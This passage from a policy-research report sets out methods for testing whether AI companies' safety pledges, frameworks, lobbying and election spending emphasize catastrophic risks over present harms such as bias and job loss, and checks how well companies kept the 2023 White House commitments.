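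Investigators should take particular care with kappa for risks that companies rarely mention, which are the ones most at issue here. Suppose each coder marks two passages out of 100 as being about jobs, but only one passage in common. They agree on 98 passages, but they would be expected to agree on about 96 by chance, so kappa is only 0.49. A single kappa for the whole codebook could hide this, so investigators should report kappa for each risk. For a rare risk, they should also print the few passages that either coder marked so that readers can judge the coding.

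### Language models as coders

A language model can code thousands of passages in the time a person needs for a few dozen. The investigator gives it the codebook and one passage at a time, and asks for a label and the exact words in the passage that justify it. The quote makes it easier to catch a label the passage doesn't support.

In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) present a tool that scores AI policies on how much they emphasize five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy. They warn that commercial language models give different answers depending on the prompt and the model, and that the value judgments behind those answers are rarely visible. They acknowledge that their own tool also depends on value judgments, but they publish its scoring rules so that users can object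 to them. A codebook for safety commitments should be public for the same reason.

To check a model, human coders should code a random sample without seeing its answers. Suppose they find 20 passages about jobs, and the model labels 15 passages as about jobs, 12 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its labels that are right, is 12/15, or 80 percent. Its recall, the share of the passages about jobs that it found, is 12/20, or 60 percent. Recall matters more for a claim that a company ignores jobs, because every passage the model misses makes the company look more neglectful. The coders should therefore check plenty of passages that the model didn't label as about jobs.

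The investigator should also run the model more than once, vary the wording of the prompt, and compare models from different developers. A model could conceivably be biased toward the company that made it, so removing company names from the passages is sensible. If recall is 60 percent for one company and 90 percent for another, the investigator needs to correct for the difference before comparing them.

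Labels from existing databases need the same checks. In AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents run from Georgetown University, President Biden's 2023 *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* of AI has nine tags for risk factors, and the Seoul commitments have none. A second editor had not yet reviewed the tags on either document, so the lack of tags doesn't establish that the Seoul text has nothing on risk. AGORA's summary of a national AI framework proposed by the White House (2026) is machine-generated and comes with advice to use it "with caution".

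### The emphasis ratio

With the passages coded, the investigator can calculate the emphasis ratio for each risk:

> emphasis ratio = (the risk's share of the company's coded passages) / (the risk's share of the baseline)

A ratio of 1 means the shares match. Suppose an investigator finds 120 passages that name a risk, including 60 about weapons and cyberattacks and 6 about jobs. Suppose also that the baseline shares are 20 percent for weapons and cyberattacks and 10 percent for jobs.

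| Risk | Passages | Company's share | Baseline share | Emphasis ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 60 | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |
| Jobs | 6 | 5% | 10% | 0.5 |

The company gives weapons and cyberattacks two and a half times their baseline share, and jobs half of theirs. But the figure for jobs is based on only six passages. If the language model described above coded the texts, with its precision of 80 percent and recall of 60 percent, the best estimate of the true number is 6 × 0.8 / 0.6, or eight. That would raise the ratio for jobs to about 0.67, without accounting for any error in the baseline.

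The two ratios are also linked, because shares must add up to 100 percent. A company that devotes half its text to weapons and cyberattacks has only half left for everything else. If the investigator sets those passages aside, jobs account for 6 of the remaining 60, or 10 percent. With the same topics removed from the baseline, jobs account for 10 of 80, or 12.5 percent. The ratio is then 0.8, so among the other risks, the company gives jobs nearly as large a share as the baseline does. The evidence in this example is much stronger for the claim that the company dwells on weapons than for the claim that it avoids jobs in particular.

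The ratio is more informative when compared for the same company before and after a bill appears, or across several companies in the same month, because no single value marks the point where emphasis becomes suspicious. The ratio also needs a reasonably long text. The White House accord is two pages long and names all its risks in one sentence, so for that text it is better to record only whether each risk appears.

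### What the three joint pledges cover

The 2023 White House text covers more than catastrophic risks. Bias appears in three of the eight commitments, in which companies promised to test for it, report on it, and research it. Chemical and biological weapons are named in one. The testing commitment covers weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, models that copy themselves, and bias, in that order. The companies also promised to label AI-generated audio and images and to work on protecting privacy and children. They promised to support training for workers but made no promise about job losses.

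The verbs are weaker for most of the present harms. Companies "will ensure" that they give significant attention to all five subjects in testing, including bias. But they "commit generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children, which scores 1 because it involves no definite step.

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) repeats most of the White House list in a single paragraph, so one can compare the two item by item. In 2023, companies promised to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, including effects on "fairness and bias". The Seoul text repeats this promise but omits fairness and bias. It also repeats the promise of research on societal risks, but without the examples of bias, discrimination and privacy. The 2023 commitment to test for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns became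 a commitment to test for "severe and novel threats".

The Seoul text does not name weapons or AI-aided cyberattacks either. Its central promises concern "severe risks", which it never defines, so large-scale discrimination could arguably count. Each company sets its own thresholds for these risks. The promise to stop if a risk stays above its threshold is the strongest in any of the three pledges. The verification terms are weaker, since companies must explain how outsiders are involved in checking, "if at all", and may withhold commercially sensitive details.

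The 2026 accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is the narrowest. Its signatories agreed to monitor models in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). They also agreed to monitor alignment and to ensure that models do not break into other systems. They mentioned no present harm to the public, such as bias or loss of privacy, though the phrase "areas like" leaves the list open.

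The accord improves on its predecessors' verification by requiring an outside auditor. But the auditor assesses only whether the company's chosen controls are "operating as intended". If a company has no control for discrimination, even an honest audit can leave it out. The signatories also didn't set a threshold beyond which they would have to stop. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes their statement that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress codified the steps without adding to them, the law would have the same gaps.

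### What the safety frameworks cover

GovAI reports that 11 other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's and that these frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation, including in California. The risks that companies choose to cover can therefore end up in law. Those choices are similar, as four of the frameworks show.

Anthropic describes its policy as a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.0 has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI with the opportunity to carry out serious sabotage, and for AI that automates research in fields such as weapons and AI itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's framework, revised in September 2025, has thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and large-scale manipulation. It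 also deals with models that might resist human control. Meta's first framework, from February 2025, covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks every year, so newer versions may exist by the time someone repeats this exercise.

OpenAI uses an explicit rule to exclude some risks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability counts only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Biased hiring software could do great damage over the years and still not meet all five criteria, because employers discriminated long before AI and a court can order a remedy. A coder should record this rule, because the question then becomes whether the criteria are reasonable rather than why OpenAI omitted discrimination.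 Requiring a harm to be new seems hard to justify if AI greatly increases an old one, but it makes sense for a document meant to catch dangers that no existing safeguard covers.

The table covers both the pledges and the frameworks. "Broad term" means a text uses only a general phrase, such as "severe risks" or "societal risks", that could include the risk.

| Risk | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Frameworks with a threshold for it | Accord, 2026 |
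|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical or biological weapons | Named | Broad term | 4 of 4 | Named |
| Cyberattacks using AI | Named | Broad term | 3 of 4 | Named |
| AI escaping human control, including by improving itself | Named | Broad term | 3 of 4 | Named |
| Deceptive AI-generated content or manipulation | Named | Named | 1 of 4 | Omitted |
| Bias and discrimination | Named | Broad term | None | Omitted |
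| Loss of privacy | Named | Broad term | None | Omitted |
| Harm to children | Named | Broad term | None | Omitted |
| Job losses | Training only | Broad term | None | Omitted |
| Concentration of AI in a few companies | Broad term | Broad term | None | Omitted |
| Environmental harm | Broad term | Broad term | None | Omitted |

### What changed over time

Between 2023 and 2026, the joint pledges dropped most of their references to present harms but kept those to catastrophic risks. Companies named bias and privacy in 2023, kept only the general phrase "societal risks" in 2024, and dropped that too in 2026. A change of signatories can't account for this, because Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic signed all three pledges. The pattern fits the accusation that companies put catastrophe ahead of present harms, at least in what they emphasize.

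OpenAI's framework narrowed too. The first version, published in December 2023, tracked cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion, and models that act on their own. The 2025 version no longer tracks persuasion, the category closest to election manipulation. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* describes the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules, including limits on political campaigning.

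Over the same period, commitments on the remaining risks became more specific in some ways and weaker in others. The accord includes an outside auditor, which the 2023 text lacks, but only the Seoul text includes a promise to stop. A critic who looked only at the list of risks would miss both changes, and a company that cited only its new auditors would leave out the loss of that promise.

### What an omission can mean

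A government may have chosen the subject of a commitment. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that 27 countries had agreed, on the last day of the Seoul summit, to work together on thresholds for severe AI risks, including help with building biological and chemical weapons. British officials had focused their first AI summit, six months earlier, on such risks. The companies that signed in Seoul were answering an invitation on that subject, so the narrower wording is weak evidence of what they wanted. The coder should therefore note who convened the signatories and who wrote the draft. Emphasis is better evidence when a company wrote the text unprompted. Anthropic's first policy, which covered only catastrophic risks, comes closer to that, although AI safety advocates had pressed for such policies.

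The amount of text is also a poor guide to priority. The most demanding promise in the Seoul commitments is one sentence long. Tests for biological weapons need long explanations because they are technical, whereas a company can promise in a few words not to sell customers' data. Although bias appears in more of the 2023 commitments than weapons do, few people would conclude that the White House and the companies considered bias the greater danger. Investigators should report the strength of the verbs alongside the counts, and should be more confident when both indicate the same priority.

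A risk that seems to be missing may also be in a document the investigator hasn't read. In February 2024, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others signed an accord on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. Two months later, several of the same companies promised to keep material showing the sexual abuse of children out of their training data. The Seoul text mentions neither elections nor children, so someone who read it alone would miss both promises. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. A fair test covers everything a company published about safety in the period and counts a risk as omitted only if it appears in none of it. Where the risk appears still matters, because a rule in a product's terms of use is unlikely to influence a legislature the way a promise made at a ceremony with the president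 might.

Finally, companies may say little about a harm because the law already covers it. Federal law has banned discrimination in hiring since 1964, and an employer that uses biased software can be liable under it. A voluntary promise not to discriminate would add little, whereas in 2023 no American law required anyone to test whether a model could provide information about weapons. This is a good explanation for why a company omits discrimination from its pledges, unless the company then asks legislators to exempt AI developers from liability for it.

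## Reading the lobbying record

A company that leaves discrimination out of its pledges may be asking legislators to shield it from discrimination lawsuits, or it may never have raised the subject with them. The lobbying record can sometimes show which is true. That record is spread across several disclosure systems, and in most of them it is easier to find how much a company spent or whom it met than what it asked for.

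### Quarterly reports in the United States

Companies that lobby the federal government must file quarterly reports under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. Each report gives the company's total lobbying spending and lists the issues and bills it lobbied on, the lobbyists who worked on them, and the agencies and chambers of Congress they contacted. It doesn't give the company's position on any bill, how much it spent on each issue, or the names of the officials its lobbyists met. People who spend less than a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying don't have to register, so a chief executive's dinner with a senator usually goes unreported.

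Suppose a company reports spending $1 million and names five issues: safety standards, copyright, privacy, energy and export controls. The company might have spent $996,000 on copyright and $1,000 on each of the others, or $996,000 on safety standards and $1,000 on each of the others, and its report would look the same. Nothing in the report supports crediting each issue with $200,000. This uncertainty also affects any comparison with a baseline. If safety standards have a baseline share of 20 percent, the company's emphasis ratio for them, measured in dollars, could be anywhere from almost 0 to almost 5.

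Totals for "AI lobbying" have the same weakness. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million in 2025 for work related to AI. The filings don't break down amounts by issue, so any such total depends on how one counts reports that list AI among other subjects. Counting the whole fee for each of these reports could greatly inflate the total.

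Counting how often a company names a bill is safer. Google lobbied on at least a dozen federal bills on AI and children's online safety in the last quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). A company that names the same bill in six reports in a row clearly cares about it, but could be trying to pass it, kill it or change one clause.

Even a named issue can cover opposite requests. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among the subjects Anthropic lobbied on that spring. Amodei has argued for tighter controls on advanced chip sales to China. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic itself, which took its models offline and set off a scramble to negotiate. The company's lobbyists could have asked for stricter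 controls in one meeting and looser ones in the next, and both requests would be listed as "export controls".

An investigator can still compare the list of issues with the company's pledges. In the same quarter, OpenAI disclosed lobbying on copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, and privacy. Of these, only cybersecurity is among the dangers named in the accord it signed that September. This difference suggests where to look for a possible gain, but it isn't evidence of steering, because companies lobby on any law that affects their costs.

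#### What the companies spent in 2026

The first-quarter figures below come from Tech Oversight, an advocacy group. The second-quarter figures come from Axios and from *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026).

| Company | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |
| Google (Alphabet) | $4.1 million | $3.57 million |
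| Microsoft | $2.6 million | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.3 million | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |

Meta spent another $5.9 million on lobbying from July to September, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). But Meta also lobbies about social media, so its total is a poor guide to how much it cares about AI law.

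*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news division of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia for the same quarter at about $7.5 million, 23 percent more than in the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter. The figures in the table add up to only $4.4 million.

Double counting is one possible explanation. Companies often hire outside lobbying firms, which file their own reports. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* explains that a company's own figure is meant to include what it paid those firms, so adding the two together counts the fees twice. An Albanian news site, 24 Orë, puts the three companies' third-quarter total at nearly $6 million, which would fit this explanation. Both counts show a rise, so it is more certain that spending rose than how much the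 companies spent.

Counting lobbyists is also complicated because a lobbyist with several clients can raise more than one company's concerns in the same meeting. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) found that the six companies in the table had 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, 30 of whom worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six.

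### The European register and meeting logs

Companies that lobby the European Union's institutions sign up to its Transparency Register. They report their yearly spending as a range, list the EU laws they are trying to influence, and name the associations they belong to. A yearly range covering all subjects is even less useful for comparing risks than an American quarterly total.

The European Union's meeting logs are more informative. European commissioners, their close advisers and senior officials must publish their meetings with lobbyists. The Commission extended this duty to lower-level managers in 2025, and members of the European Parliament have a similar duty. Each entry gives the date, the organization and a brief subject, such as "AI Act". The US Congress keeps no comparable public log.

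An investigator can use meeting logs to see whether a company met officials before or after the officials changed a draft, and how often it met them compared with consumer groups. The logs don't record what anyone asked for, and they may leave out phone calls and meetings with the junior staff who write first drafts. The subject line can also be misleading, since a meeting listed as "AI safety" might have been mostly about copyright.

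### Letters, comments and records released on request

Letters on bills are usually the best evidence of a company's position, because they name the provisions the company wants changed. In California, legislative committees also list the organizations that support or oppose a bill. But a company knows that others will probably read its letter, and some experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that companies are less supportive of regulation in private.

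An investigator can use the US Freedom of Information Act and its European counterpart to request emails, minutes and slides from private contacts with officials. Agencies may withhold trade secrets and internal deliberations, and the American law doesn't cover Congress, where much of the lobbying on AI takes place. The released records are therefore unlikely to be a fair sample of those contacts.

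Researchers cannot count on leaks, but a leaked bill that a company drafted itself shows which duties the company would accept and in what words. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reports that a draft by Anthropic became public in October 2026 and put the company on the defensive.

#### Do companies overwhelm regulators with information?

When an American agency proposes a rule or asks for information, anyone may comment. In a 2010 article, the law professor Wendy Wagner argued that companies can gain control of this process through what she called information capture, which means submitting so much technical material that other groups can't keep up.

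Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of it in comments on AI. They chose 40 dockets (collections of comments on one proposal or request) from ten federal agencies. They also filed a records request for 146 comments that agencies had not made public. After removing comments shorter than two pages and near-identical letters from mass campaigns, they had 2,664 left. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

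A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. At the same length, trade associations cited 1.67 times as many and government bodies 2.15 times as many. Civil society organizations cited 2.32 times as many and universities 2.40 times as many, or between nine and ten sources each. University comments cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of business comments, which mostly cited websites.

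Tran and colleagues had also expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, as food companies do in public health consultations. About half of business comments cited the commenter's own work, but this rate was not reliably different from that of other groups. Of the 779 commenters, 38 organizations made 55 percent of all self-citations, and only ten of those 38 were businesses.

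If companies were overwhelming regulators with research through public comments, we would expect them to cite more of it than universities do, but they cite less. Tran and colleagues reasonably conclude that comments alone give little support to the idea of information capture, though the study can't rule it out more generally. Because it compares comments of equal length, it doesn't show whether businesses submitted more material overall. A long technical comment can be hard to answer even if it cites nothing, and some of the websites may contain a company's own technical reports.

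Companies may also gain more from information they withhold, and counting citations won't reveal withheld test results. Tran and colleagues did not examine how commenters used each source, so their data do not establish that business commenters are "issue advocates" who rely on status and experience.

They also did not record which risks each commenter discussed. Coding the same 2,664 comments for risks would be a good way to test whether AI companies emphasize different risks than other commenters do.

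### Trade associations

A company can stay silent on a bill while a trade association opposes it on the company's behalf. The association's filings show how much it spent and which bills it lobbied on, but not which members pushed for its position.

An investigator should record a trade association's position separately from the positions of its partner companies. For instance, Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, lobbied against California's SB 53, but it has long said that its partner companies have no vote or veto over its positions. It would be unfair to record any of them as opposing the bill on this evidence. The investigator should also check whether a company has ever publicly disagreed with the association. Disagreement is informative because the company can lose goodwill among its peers.

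Tran and colleagues found that trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. The researchers suggest a division of labor in which companies make informal arguments and associations make the legal case. If so, an investigator who reads only the companies' comments will miss much of what the industry is asking for.

### Election spending

Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. They must name their donors, but some donors are nonprofits that don't have to name theirs, so critics call the money "dark". Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that, ahead of the 2026 midterms, AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits with ties to the industry.

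That sum includes money from opposing sides. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, back Leading the Future, which favors lighter regulation. The group and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Public First Action, a nonprofit that favors AI safeguards and works with several super PACs, said it had raised $80 million as of June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

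By late July, Anthropic had given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that wants more regulation, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) in the New York Post. If the Campaign Legal Center's total includes all of that money, it makes up more than a fifth of the total. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads a nonprofit called the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That is an overstatement given Anthropic's donations, though that side does have more money.

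These groups' goals are clearer than their finances. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, writes that the industry's super PACs consistently want a single national framework in place of state laws, and that Anthropic's contribution was restricted to policy education. This restriction may matter less than it seems, because a group that receives money for education can spend more of its other money on campaigns. Public First Action gave $3 million to a committee supporting Alex Bores, a New York legislator who ran for Congress.

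Bores was also Leading the Future's first target, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight*. He had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, a bill on the risks of advanced AI, but advertising against him attacked his former employer Palantir's work for immigration authorities. Donors may choose their targets because of AI and then pay for messages about something else, so an investigator can't tell from the advertisements what the money was for.

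It can also be difficult to see who received the money. Birnbaum (2026) reports that the Campaign Legal Center, in a complaint, accused two of Leading the Future's affiliates, American Mission and Think Big, of hiding the recipients by sending over 90 percent of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies. *The Influence Machine* notes that Public First Action doesn't disclose all its donors, so it isn't fully transparent either.

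Federal records also leave out spending on state elections, which matters because states have passed many of the laws that companies want to override. *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) reports that technology interests spent tens of millions of dollars on California's 2026 races.

### Coding positions on bills

Four codes are enough to describe a company's position on most bills: support, oppose, amend and silent. The coder should work from the company's own words, date each entry, and code each version of a bill separately. An "amend" entry should note whether the change would make the bill stricter or looser. "Silent" should mean that the coder checked letters, comments, testimony and press statements and found no position.

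California's SB 1047 shows why coders should read the original letters. The 2024 bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, writes that Anthropic "publicly opposed" it. But in July 2024 Anthropic offered its support if legislators made changes, including dropping penalties that could apply before any harm occurred. That position should be coded as "amend", in the looser direction. After legislators made some of the changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but that he wasn't certain. This position falls just short of "support", and a coder should record his uncertainty.

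OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in August 2024, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that it only asked large developers to do what they had already committed to doing. OpenAI, Google and Meta had indeed promised in Seoul three months earlier to assess their models for severe risks. But the bill would have let the state's attorney general sue them, and a company can sincerely promise to run tests without wanting a state to enforce the promise.

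On SB 53, a year later, Anthropic's endorsement is plainly "support". OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had met similar federal or European commitments, which is closest to "amend". Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom had signed it. Praise at that stage carries little risk, so it belongs in a separate field.

The code for a company's position on New York's RAISE Act depends on the date. When the legislature passed the bill in June 2025, Jack Clark of Anthropic said that the company had no official position but worried that the bill was too broad. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a narrower version that December, and both Anthropic and OpenAI then expressed support while calling for a federal law. OpenAI's record is harder to code because Brockman helped fund the campaign against the act's sponsor. He gave as an individual, so a coder should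 list the money under his name and note his connection to OpenAI.

#### Federal preemption

In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, opposed it in the *New York Times* and called for a national transparency standard. Tech Oversight lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft among the companies pushing for federal law to override state AI laws.

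A coder should record which state laws a company wants to override and what it would put in their place. Asking for one strict national law is very different from asking to remove state laws without replacing them. In a March 2025 comment to the White House, Google asked Congress to override state laws on the most advanced models, a request that could leave a state law on hiring software intact. The House's ban would have stopped states from enforcing many such laws.

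In its comment that month, OpenAI proposed that companies form a voluntary partnership with the federal government and receive relief from state AI bills in return. The proposal is especially relevant to forestalling because it explicitly offered voluntary measures in exchange for avoiding binding ones.

The table sets some of these positions beside the companies' pledges.

| Company | Its pledge | Its position on a related law | Code |
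|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No release of models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards (2023) | Would support SB 1047 if penalties applied only after harm (July 2024) | Amend, looser |
| Anthropic | Publish a safety framework (2023) | Endorsed SB 53 (September 2025) | Support |
| OpenAI | Assess severe risks and stop if it can't control them (Seoul, May 2024) | Said that the subject of SB 1047 belonged to the federal government (August 2024) | Oppose |
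| OpenAI | Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | Wanted federal or European commitments to count as compliance with state rules (August 2025) | Amend, looser |
| Meta | Assess severe risks and stop if it can't control them (Seoul) | Objected to SB 1047, partly because of its effect on open models (2024) | Oppose |
| Google | Set thresholds for severe risks (Seoul) | Asked for a federal law overriding state laws on advanced models (March 2025) | Support preemption |
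| Microsoft | Test for bias and work on protecting privacy (White House, July 2023) | Lobbied for the ten-year ban on state laws, according to the *Financial Times* (June 2025) | Support preemption |
| Nvidia | Test for bias and work on protecting privacy (White House, September 2023) | Its chief executive said that state-by-state rules would bring the industry to a halt (December 2025) | Support preemption |

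The entries on SB 1047 record that OpenAI and Meta both opposed the bill, which was about catastrophe. Their opposition is hard to reconcile with the idea that they talk about catastrophe to attract regulation in that area. It fits better with the idea that they do so to forestall regulation, since both had recently made voluntary promises on the same subject.

The entries for Microsoft and Nvidia are more relevant to present harms. Both companies promised to test for bias, and both favored limits on regulation by the states, some of which had passed laws on biased software. However, Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, publicly criticized the proposed ban. A company might reasonably believe that one national rule against bias would work better than many state rules, but that defense is much stronger if the company has proposed such a rule.

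### Scoring many positions at once

InfluenceMap, a London think tank, has scored companies on their climate lobbying since 2015, and its method is a useful model for studying AI lobbying. Its analysts fill in a grid for each company. The rows are policy questions, such as carbon taxes and energy efficiency standards, and the columns are sources, such as the company's website, its executives' statements and its replies to government consultations. The analysts score any evidence they find from −2 for opposition to +2 for strong support.

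InfluenceMap converts a weighted average of these scores into a number from 0 to 100. It calculates a second number for the trade associations the company belongs to, then combines the two into a grade from A+ to F. It also measures how intensively each company lobbies, which distinguishes a company with mild views and little activity from one that campaigns constantly. It publishes the evidence behind the scores, so companies can challenge them.

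A single average could hide the finding that matters most to a claim of steering. Suppose a company praises mandatory safety frameworks on its website (+2), then asks for weaker ones in a letter on a bill (−1) and in a comment to an agency (−1). The average is 0, or 50 on the 100-point scale, so the company looks neutral. Scored separately, its statements to the public get 100 and its requests to officials get 25. An investigator should report both numbers, because a critic who alleges steering has to show the gap between them.

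InfluenceMap can judge climate policies against what scientists say is needed to meet the goals of the Paris Agreement, but AI policy has no comparable standard. Some academic computer scientists criticized SB 1047 because they thought it would damage research and open models, so a low score for opposing the bill would not show that a company opposed safety.

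## Checking later conduct against the pledges

A company can sign a pledge and write to legislators without changing anything else it does, so its later conduct is separate evidence. A company's warning that AI-aided weapons are a grave danger looks sincere if the company then spends heavily on testing for them and delays a product because of the results, but strategic if it neglects even that risk.

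Even a company that means its pledges can steer regulators, so an investigator should also check how it handles the risks its pledges leave out. If it does good work on discrimination without publicizing it, for example, it has less to fear from a law against discrimination and less to gain from keeping one off the agenda.

### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

The most thorough check so far is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The paper scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments, including Apple, which signed in July 2024. It split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken from the wording of the text. A company scored 1 on an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 were enough to show that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise.

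Two researchers scored every pair separately and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6 percent, which they call substantial agreement. But if each gave a 1 about 53 percent of the time, the final average, they would have agreed on half the pairs by chance. Cohen's kappa would be about 0.51, below the 0.61 that Landis and Koch's scale requires for "substantial". The whole team settled the disputed pairs by discussion and published a reason for every score, so a company can challenge any score.

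The companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Amazon and Meta each scored 67. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed less than six months before the cutoff. Scores varied even more between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% |
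| Research societal risks | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Attack their own models to find flaws (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

The top score is inflated because half of the companies didn't make models that produce audio or images and automatically got full marks for labeling. The eight that did make such models averaged 84 percent. The last row has two figures because Palantir's score for protecting weights is 0 percent in the study's text but 100 percent in its charts.

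### Catastrophic risks compared with present harms

The published scores allow a rough comparison of how well companies follow through on catastrophic risks and on present harms, though Wang and colleagues did not ask whether they do better on the former. The table below uses seven indicators that mainly concern one or the other. It omits indicators that cover both, such as red-teaming, and Palantir's three disputed points. The last column covers the six members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

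| Indicator | Companies scoring 1, of 16 | Forum members scoring 1, of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| *Catastrophic risks* | | |
| Keep model weights in a secure environment | 4 | 4 |
| Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 | 1 |
| Limit which staff can reach the weights | 3 | 3 |
| Publish safety evaluations, such as tests for dangerous capabilities | 5 | 5 |
| *Present harms* | | |
| Report on societal risks, such as bias | 7 | 4 |
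| Advance privacy | 10 | 5 |
| Protect children | 11 | 6 |

Companies earned 20 percent of the available points on catastrophic risks and 58 percent on present harms. The forum members earned 54 and 83 percent, respectively. Taken at face value, these scores are the opposite of what we would expect if companies cared about catastrophic risks and neglected everything else. They would fit a harsher accusation, that companies talk about catastrophic risks but neglect them as well.

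But most of the gap probably exists because some indicators are harder to meet than others. A company can "advance privacy" with one research project, whereas it either has an insider threat program or doesn't. The fairest comparison is between publishing safety evaluations and reporting on societal risks, since both require a similar kind of document. Five companies published safety evaluations and seven reported on societal risks. Among forum members, the counts were five and four. On this evidence, companies follow through about equally on the two kinds of risk.

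### How scores can mislead

Scoring companies on public evidence favors those that publish more. A company with excellent security that says nothing about it scores 0, even though it may be silent for a good reason, since a detailed description could help a thief. Wang and colleagues point out that the companies promised to take these measures but mostly did not promise to publish proof. An investigator should therefore record "no evidence found" separately from "evidence of a breach", because combining them may make secretive companies look worse than they are.

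Vague pledges are also easy to keep. Meta earned its point for protecting children by working with two child protection organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Wang and colleagues chose to credit any constructive step, whatever else the company was doing. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that by July 2026 a jury had made a $375 million finding against Meta over children's safety. A score of 1 for "protect children" is a poor measure of how safe children are, though the finding may concern conduct that has little to do with AI.

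Companies would also have kept some promises without making them. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which serves advertising as much as safety. The most informative promises are specific and run against the company's commercial interest. To check the others, an investigator needs sources the company doesn't control, such as court records, incident databases and outside evaluators.

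### Since 2024

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework, and it is easy to check whether they did. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, included 12 published frameworks by December 2025. Four companies had joined the original 16 signatories by then, so 12 of 20 had kept this promise. Of the other eight, six had published nothing, IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight, including all three Chinese signatories, as failing to honor the commitment.

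The companies that critics most often accuse of steering, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are among the 12. It is harder to establish whether they do what their frameworks say. Anthropic and Meta told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that they had put most of their frameworks into practice, but the institute could not verify company claims.

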